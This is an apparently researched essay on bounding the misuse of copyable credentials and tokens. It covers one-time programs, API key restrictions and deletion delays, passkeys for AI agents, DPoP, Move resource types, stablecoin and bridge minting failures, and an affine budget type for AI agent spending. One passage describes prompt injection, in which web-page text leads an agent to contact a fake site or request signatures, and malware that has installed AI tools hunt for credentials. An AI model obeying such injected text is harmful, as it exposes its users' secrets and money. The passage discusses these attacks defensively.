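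These devices can make any program one-time. The method starts from garbled circuits, which scramble a program so that running it requires one key per bit of input. In the basic version, a program with a 64-bit input comes with 64 devices. The user picks an input, collects the matching key from each device and runs the program. A different input would need at least one key that a device will no longer release. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient attacker learns no more from the package than from the program's output on a single input of the attacker's choice. Their full construction also protects against users who deviate from the instructions.

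The user can copy all of the software in this scheme, so the scheme depends entirely on the stored bit, which resists copying. Such hardware is simple, but *One-Time Programs* (2022), a Cryptography Engineering blog post about later research, notes that nobody sells it. That research tries to build one-time programs from security hardware already in phones and cloud services.

For an API key, there is an easier place to keep the bit, which is the provider's database.

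### Limits that the provider enforces

If the provider marks each key as spent when it first accepts it, copies can still exist, but at most one of them works. A thief who uses a copy before the owner does uses up the key, and the owner learns of the theft when the legitimate request fails. But ten such keys, each good for one order of up to $50, can never cost more than $500, however many times they are copied. Every copy now has to pass the provider's check, which restores complete mediation.

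This only works if the provider's servers agree on which keys have been used. If two data centres keep separate lists and compare them once a minute, both can accept the same key between comparisons.

Ordinary API keys can be used repeatedly, but providers can attach conditions weaker than single use. Google Cloud lets a customer restrict a key to certain services, and also to certain IP addresses, websites or mobile apps (one of these types per key). An address restriction blocks copies used from another network, but not copies used by malicious code on the permitted server. The website restriction relies on the referrer, a line in the request that gives the page it came from. Browsers fill this in accurately, but a thief's own script can put anything there.

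Restricting a key to one service limits what someone can do with a copy, although the key can still be copied. Google announced that its Gemini API would reject unrestricted keys from 19 June 2026, citing unauthorised use and billing risks. Someone who copied an unrestricted key from an old maps project would then no longer be able to use Gemini at the owner's expense.

### Keys that hardware will not export

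Another approach avoids sending the secret at all. The client keeps a private key inside a security chip, and the provider stores the matching public key. For each login, the provider sends a new random number, the chip signs it, and the provider checks the signature. The private key never appears in a configuration file, a log or a bundle, and a thief can't log in with anything leaked from the provider's database. Passkeys, which replace passwords on many websites, work this way.

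*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes passkeys for AI agents, which currently depend heavily on secrets that can be copied. It cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools. Of these servers, 53% relied on static keys and 8.5% on OAuth, a system for granting limited access. Another survey it cites found 2,117 valid secrets in public configuration files for the protocol on GitHub. In one 2025 attack, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by having the AI tools installed there search for them.

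In Ganesan's design, a separate program keeps the keys in secure hardware and signs requests for the agent. A person approves in advance which services the agent may use and which actions it may take, and the program signs only requests covered by that approval. The software that runs the agent, not the model, supplies the service's address, so text that gets the model to contact a fake site doesn't yield a usable signature.

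Each signature also carries a counter that must increase. Suppose somebody manages to clone a key when its counter is at 40. The clone signs with counters 41, 42 and 43, and the service accepts all three. When the original next signs, it sends 41 again, and the service revokes the key. So the counter exposes a clone only once the original is used again, whereas the bit in a one-time memory prevents the second use.

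This prevents copying but doesn't limit use, because the chip will sign any number of permitted requests. An agent that obeys a malicious instruction in a web page can still request any signature within its permissions. Malicious software on the machine can also request signatures, so the authenticator has to identify which process is making each request, which is difficult on some operating systems. Ganesan excludes attackers who control the whole machine and has not yet built a full implementation, so nobody has tested how well these checks work.

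### Access tokens bound to their sender

Many services use OAuth, in which a client exchanges a long-lived credential for an access token, a string that works for a limited time. An ordinary access token is still a bearer credential. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), the internet standard RFC 9449, ties access tokens to a private key.

When the client asks for an access token, it signs the request with its private key. The server records the matching public key with the access token. The client must then send a new signed proof with every request. The proof contains the request's type and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the access token. The receiving server checks that the proof matches both the request and the recorded key. It can also store the identifiers and reject repeats.

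A copy of the access token alone is then useless. This protects against copies in logs and crash reports. It also stops a service that receives an access token from using it to impersonate the client at another service, which hiding the string can't prevent. But if the private key is an ordinary file stored beside the access token, a thief can take both. The protection depends on keeping the key where software can use it but can't read it, as modern browsers allow.

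Malicious code running inside the client can still ask for signatures, and the standard treats this as out of scope because there is probably no feasible defence at that level. The code can also sign proofs dated in the future and send them elsewhere for later use. A server can prevent that by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable number that the server has just chosen.

The DPoP proof also doesn't cover the body of the request. If the body contains the order amount, a $5 order and a $500 order sent to the same web address could carry the same proof. The standard relies on the encrypted connection to stop anyone from changing the body in transit. DPoP therefore helps establish who sent an order, but not how much that sender may spend.

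### Short lifetimes, rotation and slow deletion

The remaining option is to limit how long copies work. If an access token expires after an hour, a thief who finds it in last month's logs can't use it. A thief who acts within the hour still can, and the client needs a longer-lived credential to obtain new tokens, which means protecting that credential too.

API keys often have no expiry date, so their owners rotate them. Google Cloud's procedure is to create a new key, move every application to it, and then delete the old one. Deleting the old key disables every copy of it, including those that nobody knows about. However, if a misconfigured build tool leaked the old key, the next release will publish the new one as well. Both keys also work during the changeover, so a per-key limit temporarily allows twice as much total usage.

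All of this assumes that a deleted key stops working, but official documentation is vague about when. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM*, the guide to its identity and permissions system, warns that a change made in one place may not be visible immediately in another. It advises customers to confirm that a change has spread before relying on it, but the warning gives no maximum delay. According to Google Cloud's page, customers can restore a deleted key for 30 days, and a restored key may take a few minutes to spread.

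Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured the delay for the security company Aikido. In each of ten trials, he created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until every request had failed for several minutes. The last success came between about 8 and 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of around 16. The success rate fell erratically. One minute after deletion, it was 79% in one trial and 5% in another, presumably because different requests reached different servers. During this time, Google's console displayed a message to the customer that the key could no longer make requests.

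Ten trials from one vendor give a rough range for the delay, not a maximum, and a thief could send requests faster than Leon did. Other Google credentials stopped working much sooner in his tests, in about a minute for the newer type of Gemini key and about five seconds for service account keys, so Google's size doesn't make the delay unavoidable. Google first declined to fix the problem, then reopened the report on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug. Leon advises owners to allow 30 minutes for a deletion to take effect and to watch the key's usage in the meantime.

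The cost of a leak depends on both delays. Let D be the time from the leak until the owner deletes the key, and R the time from deletion until the provider's last server rejects it. If the provider allows at most r requests a second and none costs more than c, then

U ≤ r · c · (D + R).

At two requests a second and one cent per request, a 23-minute R costs at most $27.60. A D of one year, close to the average age of the exposures in *Keys on Doormats*, costs up to about $630,000. For long-lived keys, noticing the leak early therefore matters far more than deleting the key quickly.

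A short-lived key can work for longer after deletion than before it. If a gatekeeper creates a Google key for a five-minute task and deletes it afterwards, the key works for 21 minutes at the median delay, 16 of them after deletion.

The formula also assumes that a thief can't use the old key to get a new one. Leon cites research by Eduard Agavriloae on AWS, where deleted keys kept working for about four seconds. In that time, a deleted key with enough permissions could create new credentials, which deleting the first key does not revoke.

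## Ledger tokens backed by assets held elsewhere

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, each applying the same rules to every proposed change. The network rejects an owner's attempt to spend the same coin twice, just as a provider rejects a single-use key it has marked as spent.

People can create new currencies on a blockchain by uploading smart contracts, which are programs that the network runs. A typical contract on the Ethereum blockchain stores its currency as a table of account balances. *Resources* (Blackshear, Dill and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small bank written this way. If the programmer forgets to increase a customer's balance after a deposit, the bank keeps the money. If the code increases the balance twice, the customer can withdraw other people's deposits. The compiler accepts both versions because both are ordinary arithmetic.

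In Move, the language Blackshear and colleagues describe, the coin is itself a value that programs pass around. Facebook engineers designed Move for Libra, a digital currency that never launched. The Aptos blockchain now uses Move to settle transactions in assets worth billions of dollars.

### What Move proves about a coin

A type in Move can have up to four abilities. `copy` and `drop` let a program duplicate or discard a value, while `key` and `store` let the network keep it between transactions. A coin type is linear because it lacks `copy` and `drop`. A program holding a coin must pass it on, store it, or return it to the module that defines the type. Only that module can create coins, take them apart, or change the amounts inside them.

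Exceptions can leave a linear file handle unclosed, but they are harmless here. If a transaction fails, the network restores the state from before it began, including the location of every coin.

Move applies its checks to bytecode, the low-level form that the network executes, because anyone can write bytecode and upload it directly. The rules therefore also hold for programs that never went through Move's compiler.

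Blackshear and colleagues prove a conservation theorem for values of these types, which Move calls resources. For any sequence of steps,

After = (Before ∪ Created) \ Destroyed,

where Before and After are the sets of resources that exist at the start and end. Created and Destroyed contain only resources that their own modules made or took apart. No other code can add a resource or make one disappear.

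The theorem covers the number of resources but not the amounts inside them. Libra's coin module tracks amounts by recording a total, which rises when a privileged `mint` function creates money. The functions that split and merge coins must preserve the sum, and a reviewer can confirm that they do by reading only that module, because no outside code can alter the amounts. The coins in existence then always add up to the recorded total. This is a very good guarantee for a currency that exists only on the ledger, because there is no outside asset that the coins must match.

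Move doesn't stop a module's author from making mistakes with the module's own types. Blackshear and colleagues point out that Move would accept a version of their bank that takes a deposit of any size and always issues a credit for 7.

The proof also concerns an interpreter that checks each step as it runs. Move networks instead check bytecode once, when they load it, to save time, and the checking software has had bugs. *A Systematic Classification of Vulnerabilities in MoveEVM Smart Contracts (MWC)* (2025) mentions one from 2023 that let a program discard a resource it should have kept. *Defense-in-Depth Runtime Safety in Move* (Gao, Grieskamp and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse one, which auditors found before release. A program could wrap an uncopyable value in a function, store the function in a variable whose type allowed copying, and then copy the function, duplicating the value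 inside.

Aptos therefore repeats the type and ability checks while programs run, using separately written code. These runtime checks stopped several test exploits that had got past the loading check. On a simulated exchange, the extra checks cut throughput by 28–29%. The reduction was 10–11% on a busy machine when Aptos exempted its own framework code and ran the checks on idle processors.

### From deposit to token and back

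Ether, Ethereum's currency, exists only on Ethereum. Someone who wants to use its value on Solana, another blockchain, needs a stand-in called wrapped ether. A bridge provides it like this:

1. Ana sends 10 ether to the bridge's contract on Ethereum, which locks them.
2. The bridge's verifiers see the deposit and sign a message confirming it.
3. The bridge's program on Solana checks the signatures and mints 10 wrapped ether for Ana.
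4. Ana spends the wrapped ether on Solana, where it may change hands many times.
5. The last owner burns the 10 tokens, which removes them from circulation. The verifiers report the burn, and the contract on Ethereum releases 10 ether to that owner.

PostQuantum's *Diving into the $320M Wormhole Bridge Hack* calls the wrapped token a debt token, which is accurate because its value depends on a promise to release the ether. Dollar-backed stablecoins work similarly. A company mints one token for each dollar a customer pays in and burns the token when it pays the dollar back. The reserve is held in bank accounts and government debt, which smart contracts cannot check.

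Let S be the supply of tokens and R the reserve, measured in the same unit. Two invariants matter:

| Conservation | Backing |
|---|---|
| A transfer leaves S unchanged | S ≤ R at all times |

Conservation does not imply backing, as a short history shows:

| Event | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| Ana deposits 100 ether and receives 100 tokens | 100 | 100 |
| Ana pays Ben 40 tokens | 100 | 100 |
| The bridge mints 50 tokens for Carl, who deposited nothing | 100 | 150 |
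| Carl pays Ana 50 tokens | 100 | 150 |

Both transfers conserve the token supply, but the reserve now covers only two-thirds of it. Carl's tokens are identical to everyone else's, so nobody can tell which 50 lack backing. If all the holders try to redeem, they will get one ether for each of the first 100 tokens and nothing for the last 50.

Tokens stay backed if every mint follows a deposit at least as large, every release from the reserve follows a burn at least as large, and nothing else reduces the reserve. A type checker on the token's ledger can't establish any of these conditions, because each depends on events outside the ledger. A mint without a large enough deposit is a failure of bounded issue, where the limit is the reserve.

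### Wormhole, February 2022

On 2 February 2022, an attacker minted 120,000 wrapped ether on Solana through a bridge called Wormhole without depositing any ether. Kharif and Yang (2022), in *Hackers steal $320 million in crypto from Wormhole DeFi project*, put the value at about $320 million. Wormhole's timeline, which TechTarget reproduces, puts the exploit at 18:26 UTC and the repair at 00:33. Wormhole announced at 13:08 on 3 February, nearly 19 hours after the exploit, that ether again backed every wrapped token.

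Jump Crypto said it had replaced all 120,000 missing ether to make users whole, according to The Block's *Wormhole replenishes its blockchain bridge after $325 million exploit*. Jump belonged to the trading group behind Wormhole and could afford it, but no rule in the software obliged it to pay. TechTarget reported that 93,750 ether apparently remained in the attacker's wallet and that $10 million had been offered for the return of the stolen funds.

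The attack did not break the token's ownership rules. According to the security company CertiK, the attacker got a forged message past the verification step. The bridge's program then used its own authority to mint the tokens, so the legitimate issuer issued them wrongfully. Security researchers call a trusted program tricked in this way a confused deputy, and *Robust Safety for Move* (2021) acknowledges that Move's rules do not prevent such attacks.

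### Paxos, October 2025

PYUSD is a dollar stablecoin that Paxos issues for PayPal. At 3:12 p.m. New York time on 15 October 2025, Paxos minted 300 trillion PYUSD on Ethereum. American Banker's *Paxos mints, burns $300 trillion in PayPal stablecoin error* notes that this is more than twice the world's annual economic output. Paxos burned the tokens 22 minutes later. In a statement reproduced by Tom's Hardware, the company blamed an internal technical error during an internal transfer and said that customer funds were safe.

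The tokens never left Paxos's own wallets, according to DL News. Minutes before the error, the same wallet had burned $300 million of PYUSD, and after correcting the mistake it minted $300 million. Wharton's *Three Trillion PyUSD Minted* (the title understates the amount by a factor of 100) offers a likely explanation. The contract counts in millionths of a dollar, so dollar amounts have to be multiplied by a million before minting, and probably both the employee and the company's software did the multiplication.

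Nothing broke the ownership rules in this case either. Paxos had the right to mint PYUSD and used it to mint the wrong amount. Nothing was stolen or lost, though Coin360 reports that Aave, a large lending service, froze its PYUSD markets as a precaution.

### Would Move have prevented either?

Neither incident involved Move. Gao and colleagues note that Ethereum and Solana both run untyped bytecode, which leaves nothing for a type verifier like Move's to check. But a Move version of either issuer could have made the same mistake. Here is a simplified one for a bridge:

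```
public fun mint_wrapped(message: Message): WrappedEther {
    assert!(approved(&message));                  // the faulty check
    WrappedEther { value: amount_of(&message) }   // a new, uncopyable coin
}
```

If `approved` accepts a forgery, the function mints unbacked coins, and Move then protects those coins from duplication as carefully as any others.

A better design would use Move's types when minting tokens. The module that verifies deposits could create a `DepositProof` that can't be copied, and the mint function could require one and consume it. Other code could then neither mint twice from one proof nor substitute a value of another type. This would prevent a class of bugs that programmers on other networks have to avoid by hand. It is doubtful that it would have stopped the Wormhole attacker, because the module that creates the proofs still has to check whether the evidence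 of a deposit is genuine.

Paxos's error might have failed in Libra's coin module for an unrelated reason. The `mint` function there takes a 64-bit integer, which can hold at most about $18.4 trillion when counted in millionths of a dollar. That limit would have blocked a request for $300 trillion, but not a mistaken request for $10 trillion.

### Two failures in 2026

Resolv issued a dollar token called USR, backed by cryptocurrency. On 22 March 2026, an attacker deposited between $100,000 and $200,000 and minted 80 million USR in two transactions, one of 50 million and one of 30 million. CryptoPotato's *How the $25M Resolv USR Minting Heist Happened* relays the analytics firm Chainalysis's account that the attacker had gained access to the Amazon service holding Resolv's signing key, and could therefore authorise mints in Resolv's name. Halborn, a security company, adds that the contract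 relied on an outside service to calculate the number of new tokens and checked only that service's signature, without comparing the number with the deposit.

The attacker took about $25 million. Little of it came from the reserve, because Resolv paid out only about $500,000 in redemptions before it paused the contracts. Most of the money came from traders who bought the new USR on exchanges at what they thought was a fair price.

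According to BingX's *Resolv Labs Burns 9 Million Illicitly Minted USR Tokens After Security Breach*, Resolv held about $141 million in assets after the attack, against 102 million older tokens and 71 million illicit ones. Dividing the assets equally would have given each token about 82 cents. Resolv instead began by redeeming tokens from before the attack, for approved customers. The assets more than covered the older tokens alone, but redeeming them first requires the issuer to distinguish between tokens that the contract treats as identical.

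In the other failure, at KelpDAO in April, attackers instead got a bridge to release assets from its reserve. KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token based on ether, and its bridge relied on a single verifier to report what had happened on other ledgers. Oramas (2026), in *KelpDAO Blames LayerZero for $292M Exploit, Plans Chainlink-Powered Relaunch*, cites Chainalysis's finding that attackers fed this verifier false data. The bridge then released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. This reduced the backing for the tokens on the other ledgers, even if their supply did not change.

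KelpDAO froze its main contracts about 46 minutes later and blocked two further attempts, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026). OpenZeppelin, which audits smart contracts, found no bug in the token's code and wrote that the contracts had "performed exactly as written".

The companies dispute who was responsible. LayerZero supplied the bridge technology and ran the verifier. Its *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) blamed KelpDAO's decision to use only one verifier. KelpDAO replied that LayerZero shipped that configuration as the default. LayerZero's later report traces the breach to an attacker who had deceived one of its developers six weeks earlier and gained further access from there, so LayerZero was responsible for at least the false data.

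### What the proposed remedies check

| Remedy | What it verifies | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve attestation | The size of the reserve, usually compared with the supply | Often monthly, sometimes continuously |
| Minting limit | The size of a mint, or the total minted in a period | At every mint |
| Proof of the other ledger's state | That a particular deposit or burn took place | At every mint and release |
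| Native issue | Nothing by itself, but it removes the bridge | Not applicable |

An attestation is a report, typically by an accountant, on what the issuer held at a given moment. It covers the part of the backing invariant that outsiders can't check, because anyone can read a token's supply from the ledger but not the issuer's bank balance. Since it covers only one moment, it can miss a shortfall at other times. One snapshot at a random moment in a 30-day month would have had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of falling within Paxos's 22 minutes, and about a 1 in 40 chance of falling within Wormhole's 19 hours.

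More frequent reports don't solve this if nothing acts on them. USR had a feed that published its reserves in real time, but Pharos' *Resolv USD* concludes that it made no difference once a single key could mint without a cap. The contract would have had to check the feed before each mint and reject any that raised the supply above the reserves. By Resolv's figures, this rule would have blocked the 50 million mint, which would have raised the supply to 152 million against $141 million in assets. But it would still have allowed an unbacked mint of up to 39 million, which could have used up the surplus that protected existing holders.

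In *A Deepdive into the Resolv Labs Hack*, cointegrity points out that Resolv's contract also had no maximum on the number of tokens minted per request, only a minimum to protect customers from a bad price. A minting limit does not verify backing, but it caps the damage until someone discovers the problem. If a contract mints at most $5 million in any clock hour and the issuer reacts in 46 minutes, as KelpDAO did, the loss is at most $10 million, because the attack can span no more than two clock hours.

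The limit has to be in the contract. Wharton's analysis suggests that Paxos's software could warn employees who try to mint more dollars than exist. That would probably have caught Paxos's mistake, but a thief with the minting key could bypass the software and send a request straight to the contract. A limit low enough to have stopped Resolv's attacker would also have blocked the $300 million that Paxos meant to mint, so large issuers need a slower procedure, with more approvals, for exceptional amounts.

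Bridges can require a cryptographic proof of each deposit instead of relying on a verifier's statement. The receiving ledger tracks enough of the sending ledger to verify its blocks, and it accepts a deposit only with proof that one of those blocks contains it. This is the only remedy here that ties each mint to its own deposit, and it would have been much harder for KelpDAO's attackers to defeat than one company's servers. However, the code that checks such proofs is complicated, and Wormhole's failure was in code that checked much simpler evidence. The method also doesn't work for dollars in a bank, which keeps no public ledger.

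KelpDAO instead plans to add verifiers by moving to a system run by the company Chainlink, in which 16 independent operators handle each transfer. How much this helps depends on whether the operators get their data from separate sources, because false data in a shared source could mislead all 16.

With native issue, the company holding the reserve mints directly on each ledger where people use the token, so no bridge has to lock one version and mint another. This would have prevented a failure like Wormhole's, but it isn't available for ether on Solana, since no company issues ether. For dollar tokens, it doesn't prevent the issuer's own mistakes. PYUSD was a native token on Ethereum when Paxos mistakenly minted 300 trillion of it. An issuer active on five ledgers must also keep S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₄ + S₅ ≤ R, and none of the five contracts can check that sum without information from the other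 four and from the bank.

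## An affine spending budget for AI agents and the provider's bill

A program that limits an AI agent's spending on a language model has to set money aside for each call before anyone knows the price. Providers charge by the model token for both the text the program sends and the model's reply, and the length of the reply isn't known until it ends. A stablecoin issuer, by contrast, knows how many dollars each new coin should represent.

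In *Token Budgets*, a preprint from June, Khan (2026) collects reports of agents that overspent and builds an affine budget type in Rust as one possible remedy. Khan found no earlier published work that applied compile-time ownership to language-model costs. Khan also distinguishes the protection provided by the type from that provided by ordinary arithmetic, and finds that most of the protection comes from the arithmetic.

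### Sixty-three reported overruns

Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 projects for building or running agents, including LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGPT, for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Of 167 candidate reports, Khan kept 110, dating from 2023 to April 2026, and counted 63 as confirmed overruns. Of the other 47, 28 were gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 were requests for budget features and five were borderline cases.

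In the most expensive case reported, one user unintentionally spent about $2,150. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lost $235 in four days to a loop in the feature that shortens long conversations. In another case, a program passed an image to a model as plain text, which came to 254,201 model tokens, about 31 times what the model could accept.

Khan sorted the 110 rows by cause. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 rows, and 11 rows involve an agent that hands out work to several others at once. A second reader agreed only moderately with these groupings, so their sizes are approximate.

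The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly for having public records of overspending. As a check, Khan selected 20 popular agent projects without using budget-related search terms and found qualifying reports in 12 of them. One person classified all the reports for that check, and a project with one overrun counts the same as a project with many.

The figure of 63 is also less certain than it looks. Two people independently labelled the reports as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, statements by maintainers or feature requests, and they agreed well, with a kappa of 0.837 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But the 63 come from a coarser sorting that Khan did separately, so the kappa doesn't measure how reliable that count is.

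Khan found no case in the catalogue where anyone stopped an overrun before a user paid for it. This is only weak evidence that existing limits don't work, since people rarely file bug reports about overruns that were stopped in time.

### Reserving money before each call

Khan's `Budget` is a move-only Rust value that holds a whole number of units called micro-cents, or uc. One uc is $0.00001, so 100,000 uc make a dollar. (A true micro-cent, a millionth of a cent, would be a thousand times smaller.) The type has four main operations. `new` creates a budget, `split` divides one budget into two, `merge` joins two into one, and `spend` uses up a budget and returns the remainder with a receipt. A simplified program looks like this:

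```
let budget = Budget::new(100);              // 100 uc, or $0.001
let (parent, child) = budget.split(33)?;    // 67 uc and 33 uc
let (rest, receipt) = child.spend(31)?;     // reserves 31 uc and leaves 2
let reply = call_model(prompt)?;            // the provider charges 23 uc
let refund = receipt.confirm(23);           // gives back the other 8
```

The compiler rejects a second `spend` on `child`, any use of `budget` after the split, and any attempt to copy a budget. `spend` checks the amounts at run time, with a subtraction that fails if the result would be negative. If the call to the model fails, the program forfeits the receipt and the 31 uc stay deducted, which is safe for a spending limit.

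Any code that can call `new` can create a budget, so Khan restricts it to code that holds a special permission value, and keeps a reviewable list of the files allowed to call it. Libraries that use `unsafe` could still forge a budget, and Khan has not measured how much `unsafe` code a typical agent program brings in.

The preprint contains a mistake of the kind that this type can't catch. A comment in its longest code example says that a budget of 10,000 uc is worth $0.01, but by Khan's definition it is worth $0.10. Rust compiles the program either way. Paxos's stablecoin error probably also came from a wrong unit conversion.

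The reservation has to be at least as large as the eventual charge. Write n for the length of the request in bytes, M for the maximum number of model tokens the program lets the model write, and p and q for the prices of one model token of input and output. The program reserves

r = m · n · p + M · q.

The factor m is a safety margin. Khan sets it to 1 for OpenAI and Groq, because a piece of text should never contain more model tokens than bytes. Khan sets it to 2 for Anthropic, after finding that Anthropic counted up to 1.88 times as much input as expected for some requests with nested tool descriptions.

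Suppose a request to an Anthropic model is 4,000 bytes long and allows 500 model tokens of output, at $1 per million model tokens for input and $5 per million for output. The program reserves $0.0105. English text has roughly four bytes per model token, so the input is about 1,000 model tokens. If the reply uses 200, the call costs $0.002, about a fifth of the amount reserved.

Khan's measurements are similar. Over 5,190 calls, the reservation averaged 6.20 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.51, so some reservations must have been many times the cost. An adaptive estimator lowers the median to 2.11. Asking the provider to count the model tokens first brings the reservation to within about 10% of the cost, but adds an average of 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

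Reserving more than a call costs has little effect on an agent that makes one call at a time until the end, when the remaining money no longer covers a reservation, because the agent gets the excess back after each call. The effect is larger for agents that work in parallel. With a $10 budget and calls that cost $0.10 but reserve $0.62, only 16 calls can run at once, although the money would pay for 100. Khan also warns that 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each would tie up $3,000 a day on a prepaid account, but this figure adds up a whole day's reservations. Each reservation ends with its call, so the amount reserved at any one moment would usually be much smaller.

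### Three workers and a limit of 60 uc

The 11 reports about delegation led Khan to build a small test. A parent agent has 60 uc and starts three workers at the same time. Each makes one call that costs 23 uc, for which the program estimates 31 uc. In the version without a lock, the workers share a counter:

1. The first worker checks whether 31 uc fit within the 60. Nobody has spent anything yet, so it sends its request and waits.
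2. While it waits, the second worker makes the same check against the same counter and sends its request.
3. The third worker does the same.
4. The replies arrive, and each worker adds 23 uc to the counter. The total is 69 uc.

This happens even though Python's asyncio runs all the workers on a single thread. It switches between them whenever one waits for a reply, and that wait falls between checking the budget and recording the charge. With ten workers instead of three, the same program would have spent 230 uc.

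Khan ran five versions 30 times each on Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Version | Limit | Runs over the limit | Calls allowed per run | Spending per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python without a lock | 60 uc | 30 of 30 | 3 | 69 uc |
| Python with a lock | 60 uc | 0 of 30 | 1 | 23 uc |
| Rust, affine budget split three ways | 60 uc | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 uc |
| Rust, affine budget split three ways | 100 uc | 0 of 30 | 3 | 69 uc |
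| Rust with a lock | 60 uc | 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 uc |

In the locked versions, the first worker reserves 31 uc, which leaves 29, and the program refuses the other two. The affine version with 60 uc gives each worker 20, which is less than the estimate, so it refuses all three. A program that waited for the first refund could have made two calls in sequence, because the refund would have brought the balance to 37 uc. Splitting a budget in advance keeps the workers from interfering with one another, but it can leave shares too small to use.

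Two of the zeros are weak evidence about the race. At a limit of 100 uc, the unlocked Python version would also have stayed within budget. The locked Rust version used a much shorter prompt that cost 1 uc per call, so three calls could not have exceeded 60 uc even without the lock. Khan acknowledges the difference in prompts and relies on the number of calls allowed, which was the same as in the locked Python version.

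Khan used a temperature of 0, at which the model nearly always picks the most likely next word and gives almost the same answer every time. Thirty runs of one version therefore provide little more evidence than one run. The result also depends on the spending limit. When Khan varied it, the unlocked program overspent whenever three calls cost more than the limit, and never otherwise. The "30 of 30" result shows that the race exists and how it works, but doesn't measure how often real agents would encounter it.

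Better evidence that the cap itself holds comes from 160 runs on two models at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. No run exceeded its limit, and the program never refused a call it should have allowed. Even if all the runs were independent, the true failure rate could still be nearly 2%. The runs tested the estimate and the subtraction with varying replies, but they did not test the race.

### What the type adds to a correct counter

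Khan found that a four-line Python counter with the same estimator kept a single agent to its limit as well as the Rust type did, and that the locked Python version did the same for several agents. The Rust type makes a difference when someone writes the program incorrectly. Khan tried to translate the unlocked Python version into Rust by giving one budget to two workers, by copying the budget, and by using the parent's budget after splitting it, and the compiler rejected each attempt.

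That is useful because a lock has to be correct everywhere the program spends money, and stay correct when somebody edits the code a year later. The racy version looks correct on a quick reading and works in a test with one worker. The compiler catches the mistake before it costs anyone money.

A programmer can still write this race in Rust. `Budget`'s `available` method returns the remaining amount as a plain number, much as `as_raw_fd` returns a descriptor. A programmer could put the budget behind a lock, read the number, release the lock, call the model, and deduct the charge afterwards. The type checker accepts this because the call to the model doesn't involve the budget. Preventing it takes a `call_model` function that requires a receipt from `spend` and is the only route to the provider. Khan's claim that nobody can bypass the budget assumes such an arrangement.

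Khan also added the crate to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, with about 40 lines of code. On 40 tasks with a limit of $0.05, the program completed 22 and refused 18, after spending $0.0404. The unspent $0.0096 is consistent with the estimator's overestimates. The average call cost about $0.0018, but the program reserved 5.64 times the actual cost, or about $0.0104 per call, which was more than it had left.

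When four agents shared the $0.05, they spent $0.0400 in total and made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. A run-time check on the shared pool enforced the overall limit, and the affine type only kept each agent from duplicating its reservations. This combination wastes less money than fixed shares, but it depends on the pool's locking being correct.

### From the program's ledger to the provider's bill

A program can keep perfect accounts and still receive a larger bill. For each call i, let rᵢ be the reservation, uᵢ the charge that the program records afterwards, and cᵢ the amount the provider bills. The program returns rᵢ − uᵢ to the budget, so its ledger guarantees

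Σ uᵢ ≤ B.

The owner wants Σ cᵢ ≤ B, which follows if uᵢ ≥ cᵢ for every call. Each call's reservation must also cover its charge, so rᵢ ≥ cᵢ.

Khan's written proof instead bounds the bill by the sum of the reservations and bounds that sum by B. With refunds, the second step fails if rᵢ is the original reservation. For example, a budget of 100 uc can pay for four calls in a row that each reserve 31 uc and cost 23 uc. The reservations total 124 uc, although the agent spends only 92 uc. The proof holds if rᵢ is instead the part of the reservation that the program keeps after the refund.

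Several assumptions connect the ledger to the bill, and Khan labels the important ones A1, A6, A7 and A8.

Under A1, the program never underestimates the input. A1 can fail if the provider adds text to a request after the program sends it, or changes how it divides text into model tokens. Anthropic's margin of 2 leaves little room above the 1.88 that Khan observed. Khan found no underestimates in two larger sets of 178 and 243 test requests. In a Python simulation, however, a cruder estimator let spending reach 168% of the limit on Anthropic and 153% on Groq. All the workloads were retry loops with text. A request that gives only an image's web address would be harder to estimate, because an 80-byte address can lead to a charge for hundreds of model tokens.

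According to A6, the provider never bills for more output than the program allowed. Khan considers this false for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text that the user may not see. This hidden text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible reply. A program that reserves enough for 1,000 model tokens of output at $15 per million sets aside $0.015. Another 10,000 hidden tokens would raise the charge to $0.165.

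Khan's objection seems too broad, at least for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* explains that its output limits include reasoning. A program can therefore reserve enough for an OpenAI reasoning model by setting a limit that covers both the reasoning and the answer. If the limit is too low, the model may use most of it before writing anything the user can read.

A7 requires the recorded charge to be at least the amount billed. Programs usually copy the charge from a usage report that comes with the reply, and Khan cites four bug reports from Pydantic AI, a Python framework, in which that information was missing or wrong. Many programs receive a reply piece by piece, with the usage report at the end. If the program cancels the reply partway through, it may never get the report, but the provider can still charge for the text the model produced. Recording a charge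 of zero would then refund money the agent has already spent.

To see how much this matters, Khan simulated providers that report only part of the usage. Each row covers 1,000 sessions with a limit of 2,000 uc:

| Usage reported | Sessions over the limit | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0% |
| Half | 666 | 13.9% |
| One fifth | 1,000 | 137.9% |
| One tenth | 1,000 | 354.4% |

At one tenth, the bill averages about 4.5 times the limit instead of ten times, because the program stops once the money left in its ledger can't cover the next reservation. In these sessions, more than half of the ledger's money was still unspent when it stopped. The bill would come closer to ten times the limit if the budget were much larger than the cost of a single call.

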